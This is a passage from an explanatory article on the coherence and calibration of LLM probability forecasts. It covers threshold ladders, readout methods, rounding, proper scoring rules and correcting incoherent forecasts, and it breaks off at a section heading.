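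The agent's estimate was only 3% above the threshold, so the high turnout does not by itself show that 25% was unreasonable. But if 1.34 million was its middle estimate, with higher and lower turnouts equally likely, the chance of exceeding 1.3 million had to be more than 50%. An unstable ratio justifies moving the answer closer to 50%, not far below it. With a standard deviation of 15%, for example, the answer would be about 58%, and a forecast of 25% would fit a middle estimate of about 1.17 million. The agent might have had other reasons to expect a lower turnout, such as weak turnout in earlier mayoral elections, but Schwarz reports only the remark about the ratio.

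The three other cases are less convincing as examples of a mismatch:

- The agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto by the end of the year. It had described the way this could happen, and the Council adopted a resolution in just that way in November.
- It gave a 10% chance that the United States or Venezuela would confirm direct contact between their governments, although it had noted that escalation creates pressure for diplomacy. Trump called Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in November.
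- It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, and the actual fall was about 5%. The agent had written seven paragraphs on why the peso would fall and one bullet point on the election result that supported it.

A forecaster can describe how an event might happen and still reasonably consider it unlikely, so the first two answers don't contradict the agent's reasoning. The peso forecast is consistent with most of what the agent wrote. The fault there seems to be one-sided analysis, and the answer was overconfident.

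These cases were selected from 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, which experts reviewed knowing how the events had turned out. Schwarz calls them rare in the article's title. FutureSearch, which published the article and created the benchmark, also sells forecasting, so it has a commercial interest in showing where a general-purpose model goes wrong. Schwarz suggests that training models not to sound overconfident may have made them less likely to accept their own conclusions, but does not test this. The ballot example still shows that a model can find the right figures, compare them with the threshold and yet give an answer on the wrong side of 50%.

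Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, found similar failures in a more systematic test. They gave models a series of past measurements and a text with information that should change the forecast. One text explained that zeros in the data came from maintenance periods, so the model should ignore them when projecting the trend. The model had to explain how the information should affect the forecast, then give its numbers. Three LLM judges compared each explanation with a correct one that human evaluators had checked.

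Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, explaining the effect correctly and forecasting much better in 75% of the 71 tasks. In other cases, models explained the effect correctly but their forecasts did not improve enough, which Ashok and colleagues call the "execution gap". Basic difficulty with numbers is an unlikely cause, because the best LLMs forecast about as well as a specialised forecasting program without the text.

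The size of the gap depends on how the study defines success. In the main results, a model succeeded only if the text cut its error by at least half, so a model that applied the information only partly could count as failing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest average error of any model with an ordinary prompt, but it succeeded less often by this measure than some much smaller models. The gap persisted when the researchers set the required improvement anywhere from 30% to 80%. The models were predicting future values, not the probability of passing a threshold, so these results show only that the same kind of failure is possible when models estimate such probabilities.

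*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found similar evidence in data analysis, a related task. It examined wrong answers from AI agents that had looked through the data before answering. In 32% of those cases, the correct value had already appeared in the output of the agent's tools.

### Does the written reasoning determine the forecast?

Even a correct calculation may not help if a model's reasoning has little effect on its final number. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), using Eternis-Forecaster, a family of fairly small models trained for forecasting. The models had to give a short answer, such as a name, and their confidence that it was correct. In one experiment, the researchers made the larger model answer without reasoning first.

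The model's confidence hardly changed when it reasoned before answering. The rank correlation between its confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90 on the main set of questions, and the model gave the same answer 67% of the time. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. This suggests that its forecast was largely determined before it wrote any reasoning, though it could still have used the numbers in the prompt.

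In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the smaller model's prompt. In 460 cases, this changed the stated probability by more than five points. In 23% of those cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance, so a reader could not have learned from it that the article mattered. However, each probability was an average of only three answers, so some of the shifts may have been random. The influence of false information was easier to see, because when the researchers inserted a misleading article, the model usually adopted its claim and cited the article.

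Reasoning seems to matter more in larger general-purpose models. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. With GPT-5.1, for example, it averaged 11.3 and the other bot averaged 4.6. The eight results are not fully independent because all the pairs answered the same questions, but they make it unlikely that reasoning has no effect on these models' answers.

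Ratings of a model's reasoning cannot show whether the model worked out the quantity it was asked about. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used an LLM to judge, among other things, how well each forecast matched the reasoning before it, and human raters gave similar scores. But a model that arrived at a number first and then wrote reasons to fit it would still get a high rating.

An experiment with a threshold ladder could separate these explanations. The tester would ask each question in three versions: alone, with the current population and past growth, and with those figures plus the growth required to reach the threshold. If the probabilities fall properly as the threshold rises only in the second and third versions, the model was probably missing the basic figures. If they fall properly only in the third, it had the figures but did not do the calculation. If they barely fall even then, the model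 is not using the calculation it was given, or is answering some other question.

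## Does the answer depend on how the number is obtained?

A model can give different probabilities for the same event depending on how a user obtains the number. A poor forecast might therefore come from the method used to obtain it, even if the model's internal calculations contain a better estimate. For example, a model could internally distinguish a town of 1,000 people from a city of 100,000 and still write 35% for both.

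An LLM writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The usual way to get a probability estimate is to ask the model for one and use the number it writes. Another way, called a token readout, is to ask a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. If "yes" has 30%, "no" has 60% and other words share the remaining 10%, the estimate is 30 / (30 + 60), or 33%.

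The token readout measures how likely the model is to answer "yes", which may differ from how likely the event is. A model trained only to predict recorded outcomes should give "yes" a probability of about 35% when 35% of similar events happen. But chat assistants go through further training that rewards good answers. "No" is the better one-word answer for any event with a 35% chance, so a chat assistant may put nearly all the probability on "no". A written number avoids this problem, but the model's choice of digits may depend partly on which numbers are common in its training text.

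Neither written answers nor token readouts automatically give sensible probabilities. In a test with questions about animals in *Depth or Description?* (2026), language models wrote exactly 0% or 100% in 89 to 99% of cases. The token readouts of one model, Google's Gemma, were nearly as extreme, with 94.7% below 1% or above 99%. Their log loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 0.693, the same as answering 50% every time. Dividing the log-odds by about 6.5, which turns 99% into 67%, reduced the loss to 0.261, so the readouts evidently contained useful information but were too extreme.

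The best readout can also depend on a model's training. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) used language models to predict shoppers' behaviour, such as whether they would redeem a coupon. In 12 of 13 comparisons, an immediate readout ranked the shoppers more accurately than one taken after the model had written a short rationale. The exception was a model with no training for the task. Asking for a written number before any verdict could cut the Brier score from 0.47, which is worse than answering 50% every time, to 0.15, but the written number was worse for models whose token readouts were already well calibrated.

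### Two readouts of the same model

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li) tested how much the readout (how the probability is obtained) affects coherence. It compared two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B, an LLM that anyone can download, with Jev, a new kind of model from TypeSafe. Jev reads a text and a question and returns a probability without writing an answer.

The test used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. Of these texts, 100 were pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The other 60 were medical abstracts without their conclusions, labelled by whether the findings supported the answer "yes", supported "no", or were inconclusive. For each label, Li, He and Li asked in separate requests whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of complementary questions.

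| | Jev | Qwen, token readout | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19% | 67% | 12% |
| Pairs with both answers above 50% | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 50% | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen's two readouts erred in opposite directions on the same texts and questions, so much of its incoherence must come from the readout. When the label was "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), the token readout averaged 11% for "the label is entailment" and only 42% for "the label is not entailment". Qwen's written numbers were off by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's answers, but their errors were larger when they occurred.

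A system that always answers near 0% or 100% has little room for this kind of error, which might have favoured Jev. To check this, Li, He and Li compared the two only on pairs where Jev and Qwen's token readout gave similar probabilities for the label. Jev's average error was still lower, at 0.028 compared with 0.257 for Qwen.

They also measured how much of Jev's error could be random. They asked every question twice, recorded how much each pair's total changed, and divided that change by the square root of 2 because both runs contribute noise to it. If a total goes from 1.03 to 1.01, for example, the change is 0.02 and the result is about 0.014. The average result over all pairs was 0.013. This is the noise floor, the error that a coherent system with Jev's random variation would show. Jev's actual error was 0.064, about five times as large, and averaging its two answers to each question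 only reduced the error to 0.063.

Jev's errors were much larger for intermediate probabilities, averaging 0.142 when its probability for a label was between 30% and 70%, compared with 0.018 when the probability was at most 10% or at least 90%. An answer of 35% falls in the range where its errors were largest.

Jev's answers were less consistent when there were three options. When asked about each label separately, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, when they should add up to 1. The total was above 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Jev can also take all three options in a single question, in a format that requires the probabilities to add up to 1. Its probability for a given label differed between the two formats by an average of 0.09.

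Wording also affected the estimates. If the labels are X, Y and Z, then "not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event. Jev's answers to these two wordings differed by 0.060 on average, and Qwen's token readouts by 0.106. Both gave "either Y or Z" the lower probability on average. Li, He and Li did not test ordinary rewordings of a question, so some of the error they measured for negation may come from a general sensitivity to phrasing.

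The labels also provided nested events to check. If label Y applies, label X does not, so "Y" can't be more likely than "not X". Jev broke this rule by more than 5 percentage points in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen's token readout did so in 14.5%. None of these questions involved a forecast or a quantity, and Qwen ran without its reasoning mode. The results show that a readout can cause incoherence, but they don't show how either model would respond to a population threshold.

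### How a pull toward the middle changes a forecast

Jev's three-way totals resemble a pattern that psychologists had found in people and that researchers later found in early chat models. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and half about politics and society. For each pair, they asked separately about the individual events and combinations of them, then put the answers into formulas that should equal zero. Two of these were

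$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0,$$

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ without }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0.$$

The first formula adds two probabilities and subtracts two, so if every answer is 10 percentage points too high, the errors cancel and the result is still zero. The second adds two and subtracts only one, so the same error gives a result of 0.10. When people give the estimates, formulas with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms average near zero. Formulas with one extra added term average above zero, and those with two extra average about twice as far above it. All four LLMs showed a similar pattern, though the larger models deviated less.

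Zhu and Griffiths considered two explanations, both of which start from a coherent underlying probability. In the first, the forecaster estimates this probability from a number of mental samples but misreads some of them. If a fraction *d* are misread, the average estimate for an event with probability *p* is

$$(1-d)\,p + d\,(1-p).$$

For an unlikely event, nearly all the samples are "no", so the misreadings mostly turn "no" into "yes" and raise the estimate. For a likely event, they lower it.

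The second explanation, the Bayesian sampler, has no misreadings. The forecaster draws *N* samples and combines them with a prior expectation, formed before seeing any samples, whose strength is β. When the prior is centred on 50%, the average estimate is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,p + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With eight samples and a β of 1, the Bayesian sampler's average estimate is 0.8*p* + 0.1. Misreading a tenth of the samples gives the same average, so it is impossible to tell from average answers which explanation is right. Zhu and Griffiths favoured the Bayesian sampler because they saw a mathematical connection between predicting the next word and Bayesian inference. They offered this as a conjecture, and their experiment did not show that LLMs draw samples this way.

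Either process would change a threshold ladder considerably. The table starts with the illustrative probabilities for a town whose median forecast is 700 residents, then moves each one toward 50%, keeping either 80% or 30% of its original distance.

| Threshold | Original estimate | 80% of the distance kept | 30% of the distance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 88% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 39% | 46% |
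| 10,000 | 0.4% | 10.3% | 35.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.00003% | 10.0% | 35.0% |

Even the weaker pull raises the chance of 100,000 residents from about one in three million to one in ten. It also makes the answers for 10,000 and 100,000 almost equal, but it only narrows the gap between 1,000 and 100,000 from 36 points to 29. The stronger pull raises the answer for 100,000 to 35% and the answer for 1,000 to 46%. A pull toward 50% can therefore explain a probability that is far too high for a city of 100,000, but it can't explain an answer of 35% for both 1,000 and 100,000.

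A pull toward 50% also keeps the probabilities of an event and its complement adding up to 100%, because it raises one by as much as it lowers the other. With three rival outcomes, however, it pushes the total above 100%. Jev's total of 114% would fit a pull that leaves each probability at 72% of its original distance from 50%. This pull would give an average of 62% for "either Y or Z", matching Jev's average. But it would also give 62% for "not X", where Jev's average was 67%. The pull can therefore explain only part of Jev's error, and it does not fit Qwen's token readout at all, because the three-way totals there averaged only 71%.

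Random variation could also produce a tie. Suppose a forecaster's answers average 36% for one threshold and 5% for the other, and each varies with a standard deviation of 18 points, as FiveThirtyNine's answers about Jannik Sinner did. If the variation roughly follows a bell curve, the two answers will round to the same multiple of 5% about 4% of the time. Chance could therefore explain a tie in a single pair of runs, but not ties on most threshold ladders.

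### Favourite numbers

LLMs use only a small share of the numbers from 0 to 100 when they write down a probability. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models how confident they were in their answers to test questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common ones made up 78 to 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68% of cases, but only 79% of those answers were correct. The models still favoured round numbers on unusual scales. In the Jev study, Qwen's 960 written probabilities took only eight values, and 70% of them were either 5% or 95%.

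These tests measured confidence in answers or labels, not forecasts, but we can calculate how rounding would affect a forecast. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a probability by at most 2.5 points, so it can make 36% and 34% equal, but not 36% and 0.4%. Rounding matters more for the upper thresholds, where the true probabilities are all close to zero. A model that never gives a probability below 5% will give the same answer for 10,000, 100,000 and a million residents.

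A strong default would change a model's answers more than rounding would. Suppose a model tends to write 35% for anything that seems possible but unlikely, and the question moves its answer only slightly from that number. For estimates of 36% and almost 0% to both become 35% after rounding to the nearest 5%, the answer could keep no more than about 7% of the distance between the model's estimate and the default. A default that strong could produce Alexander's tie, but the number in the question would then have almost no influence on the answer, much as if the model had never used the threshold in a calculation.

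Token probabilities can recover some of the detail that a written number hides. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, did this by taking a weighted average of the digits a model might have written:

$$10\times(\text{average first digit}) + (\text{average second digit}).$$

Suppose a model answers with a two-digit percentage whose second digit is always 5. For a threshold of 1,000 residents, it gives a 60% probability to a first digit of 3 and 40% to a 4. For 100,000 residents, it gives 60% to a 3 and 40% to a 2. If the model writes the most likely digits, it answers 35% both times, but the probability-weighted averages are 39% and 31%. The identical answers would hide a difference of 8 points, though even that is much smaller than a sensible difference between the two thresholds.

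On four sets of classification questions, the written answers of an older Qwen model took at most 12 distinct values, while the weighted averages took at least 630. The averages were somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but calibration hardly improved. Computing the averages requires access to token probabilities, which several commercial services do not provide.

Round answers can make a model look worse at ordering events than it is, because they produce ties that a test may count as failures. Freedman and Toni, in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on claims of uncertain truth, such as whether left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 5 percentage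 points in 82% of pairs and by more than 15 in 46%. GPT-4o gave a more specific version of the claim a lower probability in only 66% of pairs, and a more general version a higher probability in 74%. Both of these comparisons counted ties as failures.

Freedman and Toni also tried weighting the numbers that GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini might have written by their token probabilities.

| | Written number | Weighted average |
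|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: specific version lower | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o: general version higher | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-4o: negation total off by more than 15 points | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini: specific version lower | 63% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini: general version higher | 77% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o mini: negation total off by more than 15 points | 45% | 44% |

The order improved, as it would if the weighting broke some ties, but the large negation errors did not shrink. Rounding is too small to cause errors that large. The evidence from GPT-4o mini is stronger because it covers 400 claims, while the GPT-4o figures come from only 100.

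The prompt may have made the ordering task harder because it included an instruction to "err on the side of caution and output moderate probabilities" when unsure. Moving both answers toward 50% narrows the gap between a claim and its more specific version, so rounding or random variation can more easily hide the difference. An instruction unrelated to the event can change the measured result, as irrelevant remarks in a prompt can.

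### Do stated probabilities match the model's choices?

A better estimate might also come from inside the model rather than from its words. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that use the numbers inside a model's network, to predict whether its forecast would be right. The smaller Eternis forecaster was right only 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%. The probe reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.3 to 4.4 points.

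This doesn't prove that the model had a better estimate that it failed to express. The probe was trained on known outcomes, so it could have learned to correct the model's overconfidence, and it was no better than the stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. The evidence from a second model, GLM-4.5-Air, is stronger. Given one right and one wrong forecast, the probe gave the right one the higher score 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated confidence. The stated confidence seems to have left out some information available inside that model.

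A model's choices may also show whether it uses the probability it states. Smolin and Wilder (*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026) tested this in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 500 cases in each setting and asked 16 questions about each case, each in a different form. In three of the questions they asked how likely something was, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

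Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single hidden number for each case that could explain all the answers. For the most capable models, they estimated this number from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, a single written probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of the other answers combined. The written probability was a much poorer guide to the behaviour of weaker models.

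The researchers also presented the same decision in three equivalent ways. They told a model to act if the probability was above 20%, told it to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that would gain four points if the event happened and lose one if it did not. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet, but the strongest models acted at nearly the same probability in all three versions.

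Such a bet could help explain a tie. If a model writes 35% for both 1,000 and 100,000 residents, it should accept a four-to-one bet on each. If it consistently accepts only the bet on 1,000, its choices depend on size in a way its written number does not show. If it accepts both, a poor readout is a less likely explanation for the tie. Smolin and Wilder's questions did not vary a threshold in this way, so their results cannot show which would happen.

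An earlier study, which Wilder co-wrote with a different group, found a similar difference between strong and weak models. In that study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), models gave the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate session, made a medical decision. The decisions added some information about whether the patient was ill that the stated probabilities lacked, but only a little for the strongest models. The stated probabilities therefore left out some of what the models had inferred about the diagnosis.

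But a model may not have one fixed probability to report. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several different passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers came from which passage the model had written. In one passage about a town, a model might start from the current population, while in another it might consider only the news. If the model never calculates how much the town would have to grow, a better readout can't recover that result.

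## Are consistent forecasts more accurate?

Anyone with an incoherent set of forecasts can replace it with a coherent set that will get a better total score, whatever happens, but a coherent forecaster isn't necessarily more accurate than an incoherent one. Models that contradict themselves less tend to forecast better. That evidence compares models with each other, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of any single forecast.

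### A guaranteed improvement

The guarantee holds for proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) shows that the squared error used in the Brier score is proper. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 60% chance, reporting 60% gives an expected squared error of 0.24, while reporting 65% raises it to 0.2425. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. Reporting 60% gives an expected absolute error of 0.48, and exaggerating to 65% lowers it to 0.47.

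Their theorem is that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a better total score in every possible outcome, while no such replacement exists for a coherent set. The total score is the sum of the scores for all the questions in the set.

In the election example from Yuan and colleagues, the forecaster gives contradictory probabilities, with a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. The nearest coherent pair is 45% for both. Replacing an incoherent set of forecasts with the nearest coherent one is called a projection, and here it lowers the total squared error in all three possible outcomes.

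| Result | Total error, 40% and 50% | Total error, 45% and 45% | Forecast that gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No win by 1% or more | 0.410 | 0.405 | 1% margin |
| Win by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 | Neither |
| Win by 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 | 5% margin |

The reason is geometric. On a graph of the two probabilities, the coherent pairs form a triangle whose corners are the three possible outcomes. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that turns out to be correct. Moving a point from outside the triangle to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to every corner. If *f* is the original forecast, *g* its projection and *v* any corner, then

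$$|v-g|^2 \le |v-f|^2 - |f-g|^2.$$

The total error therefore falls by at least the squared distance between the old and new forecasts. In the election example, each forecast moves by 0.05, so the error falls by at least 2 × 0.05², or 0.005.

Correcting a small contradiction gains very little because the distance is squared. FiveThirtyNine's answers of 53% for Trump and 65% for Harris were badly incoherent, yet lowering each by nine points would have reduced the total error by only 0.016, whichever of them won. With Trump's win, it would have fallen from 0.643 to 0.627.

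The best correction depends on the scoring rule. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains that each proper rule has a matching measure of distance. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to a low threshold and 20% to a higher one. Under squared error, the nearest coherent answer is 10.5% for both. Under the logarithmic score, it is 4.8% for both. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The arbitrage score used by Paleka and colleagues is the logarithmic version of the same guarantee. The trader's guaranteed profit equals the amount by which the trader's coherent prices will outscore the original forecasts.

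All this depends on the questions being related in the way the correction requires. If the two election questions relied on different vote counts, the candidate could win by 5% on one count but not by even 1% on the other. The total error would then be 0.410 for the original pair of forecasts and 0.505 for the corrected pair.

### Why a single forecast can get worse

Yuan and colleagues warn that projection can make a correct forecast less accurate. If the true probabilities are 50% for the 1% margin and 40% for the 5% margin, moving both forecasts to 45% makes them more accurate. But if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, projection moves the forecast for the 1% margin from the correct 40% to 45%.

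This may seem to conflict with the theorem, but the theorem concerns only the total. When an event has a true probability *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

| Question | True probability | Expected error before | Expected error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win by at least 1% | 40% | 0.2400 | 0.2425 |
| Win by at least 5% | 30% | 0.2500 | 0.2325 |
| Total | | 0.4900 | 0.4750 |

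The forecast for the 5% margin gains more than the forecast for the 1% margin loses. Someone who uses both can expect to benefit, but someone who cares only about the 1% margin would have been better off with the original. Similarly, lowering both of FiveThirtyNine's election answers would have improved the forecast for Harris, who lost, and worsened the one for Trump.

Giving one question more weight reduces this problem but does not remove it. Predd and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when each question has its own proper scoring rule, so a user could count errors on the 1% margin nine times as heavily. The nearest coherent answer would then be 41% for both margins, which is closer to the original 40% but still slightly worse if 40% was right.

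### Coherent forecasts that are useless

The theorem compares an incoherent set of forecasts with a corrected version of the same set. It doesn't rank different forecasters, and a coherent forecaster can easily be less accurate than one who makes small arithmetic mistakes.

Suppose two forecasters estimate the population of a town that has 400 residents. One gives a 30% chance of at least 1,000 residents, 1% for at least 100,000 and 31% for the range in between. These answers are incoherent, because the last two should add up to the first but total 32%. The other forecaster answers 35%, 35% and 0%, which is coherent but ignores the difference between a small town and a city.

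| Residents on the date | Total error, incoherent forecaster | Total error, coherent forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 0.186 | 0.245 |
| 1,000 to 99,999 | 0.966 | 1.545 |
| 100,000 or more | 1.566 | 0.845 |

The incoherent forecaster does better unless the town becomes a city of 100,000. Projection would guarantee that forecaster a gain of only about 0.0001, far less than the differences between the two columns. The other forecaster's answers are much more seriously flawed, but projection would leave them unchanged because they are already coherent.

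A forecaster can be coherent and perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the case. Li, He and Li give an example in *Beyond Calibration*, where exactly one of three labels applies to each text. A system could always give a probability of one third that a particular label applies and two thirds that it does not. These answers are calibrated because, on average, a label applies one time in three. They also pass every coherence check in the study, even though they are the same for every text. To check that the real systems were more informative than this, Li, He and Li measured how often the label with the highest probability was correct. The rate was 63.8% for Jev and 56.3% for Qwen's token readout, compared with 33% for guessing.

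Extreme confidence can be just as coherent. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and who therefore gives 100% to the highest of four ranges of returns and 0% to the others. If the actual return falls in another range, the average squared error over the four ranges is 0.5. Giving 25% to each range would reduce the error to 0.1875. The theorem can't be used to correct the absurd forecast, because that forecast would get a perfect score if the stock really did rise by 150%.

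### Do more consistent models forecast better?

These examples show that coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, but more coherent forecasters could still tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the inconsistency of each of their 2024 forecasters with its Brier score. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

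| Check | Sites, frequentist | Sites, arbitrage | News, frequentist | News, arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| But | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Consequence | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
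| Negation | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.13 | −0.36 |
| And-or | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Or | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.31 | −0.24 |
| All checks together | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best. The consequence check, which covers nested events such as population thresholds, correlated moderately with accuracy on questions from forecasting sites and weakly on news questions. The "but" check, which includes the interval question, correlated more strongly in three of the four columns.

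Many of these figures are too uncertain to interpret individually. The comparison covered 14 forecasters on the site questions and 12 on the news questions, and several were the same model run with and without reasoning. With so few forecasters, a correlation below about 0.55 could easily be due to chance. Paleka and colleagues also left out forecasters that scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

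General ability probably explains part of the relationship, since a more capable model may be both more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for site questions and 0.38 for news questions. The conditional checks predicted accuracy better than MMLU did, but the negation check predicted it less well than MMLU on news questions.

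Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship in the newer models they tested. When they ranked 15 models by coherence and by Brier score, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But the models differed little in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy, while 101 differed clearly in coherence.

Some of this relationship follows from the theorem, because incoherence itself lowers accuracy. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average incoherence score of 0.199, so in a typical case at least one of its 14 answers would have to change by about that much to make them coherent. That correction would lower its Brier score by at least 0.199² / 14, or about 0.003. The most and least accurate models differed by 0.019, so the guaranteed improvement is a small part of that gap, though the actual improvement could be larger.

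Memorization could also contribute, because several of the models finished training after the trading days in the test and their training data may have included some of the returns. A model that had memorized an outcome could answer 0% or 100% to every question about it, which would make its answers both accurate and coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, came out before the test period, so memorization cannot explain its result.

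Even a perfect correlation between consistency and accuracy across models would be based on each model's averages, so it couldn't identify the wrong answer in a contradictory pair or show that a consistent pair is right. A better test would compare one model's consistent answers with its inconsistent ones. It would need to control for difficulty, because events with a probability near 50% produce large squared errors even for a perfect forecaster and leave more room for answers to disagree.

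A correlation also does not show that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues used ArbitrageForecaster to correct GPT-4o mini's answers, consistency improved on the checks they corrected for, but accuracy did not reliably improve. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a better total score for the whole group of questions corrected together. The program generated related questions and corrected all the answers together, but it kept only the corrected answer to the original question, and they measured the accuracy of that answer alone.

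### Better calibration can leave contradictions in place

Improving a model's calibration doesn't necessarily make it coherent either. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested this with factual questions instead of forecasts in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They measured confidence in several ways, including asking the model for a number and having it answer a question 16 times to see what share of the answers agreed.

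Some of their questions had two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Giving the model the answer to the first step should make the question easier. But when they measured confidence by the share of matching answers, a Qwen model was less confident with this answer than without it on 31% of questions.

That figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model is asked where a film's director was born, and it is 90% sure that the director was a woman whose birthplace it knows. It will be about 90% confident in its answer. If the prompt then names a different director, whose birthplace the model doesn't know, its confidence should fall. The test counts this reasonable change as a contradiction. A related test has the same weakness. It multiplies the model's confidence in the correct first answer by its confidence in the second step, and compares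 the result with its confidence in the full answer. With only 16 answers per question, random variation could also reverse the order of some close pairs.

The results depended heavily on how confidence was measured. When the Qwen model wrote down its confidence, the numbers were nearly always close to 100%. They broke the order rule on only 4.9% of questions, because almost all of them were equal. Although the written numbers looked more consistent on this check than the share of matching answers, they were much less accurate. Their calibration error, a measure of the typical gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, was 0.778, compared with 0.251 for the share of matching answers. The problem showed up in a partition check, because the model gave nearly 100% to several rival answers to the same question.

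Matta and colleagues then examined three changes that lowered calibration error in other models, using the share of matching answers.

| Change | Calibration error | Effect on consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on human feedback | 0.365 to 0.325 | Error on two-step questions rose by 15% |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | 0.271 to 0.212 | Error on two-step questions fell from 0.244 to 0.144; sensitivity to wording barely changed |
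| Using 16 answers instead of 4 | 0.436 to 0.339 | Sensitivity to wording rose from 0.438 to 0.508 |

According to the paper's abstract, common methods of improving calibration leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, but these results are more mixed. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the error on two-step questions by 41%, but a substantial error remained. Training on human feedback improved calibration but made the model's confidence less useful. The model gave a correct answer higher confidence than an incorrect one 59% of the time before the training and 50% of the time afterwards, the same as guessing.

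## Can inconsistent forecasts be repaired afterwards?

A user can make a set of inconsistent forecasts coherent with arithmetic alone, without asking the model again. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* gives two reasons to do this. People who learn that their beliefs conflict may want the closest coherent set, and a dealer who quotes prices on several events needs them to be coherent to avoid giving traders a guaranteed profit. But the arithmetic uses no information about how towns grow, so the probability that a town reaches 100,000 people can still be far too high. A newer method also uses the reasoning behind each forecast, and it has improved accuracy more.

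### Rescaling a partition

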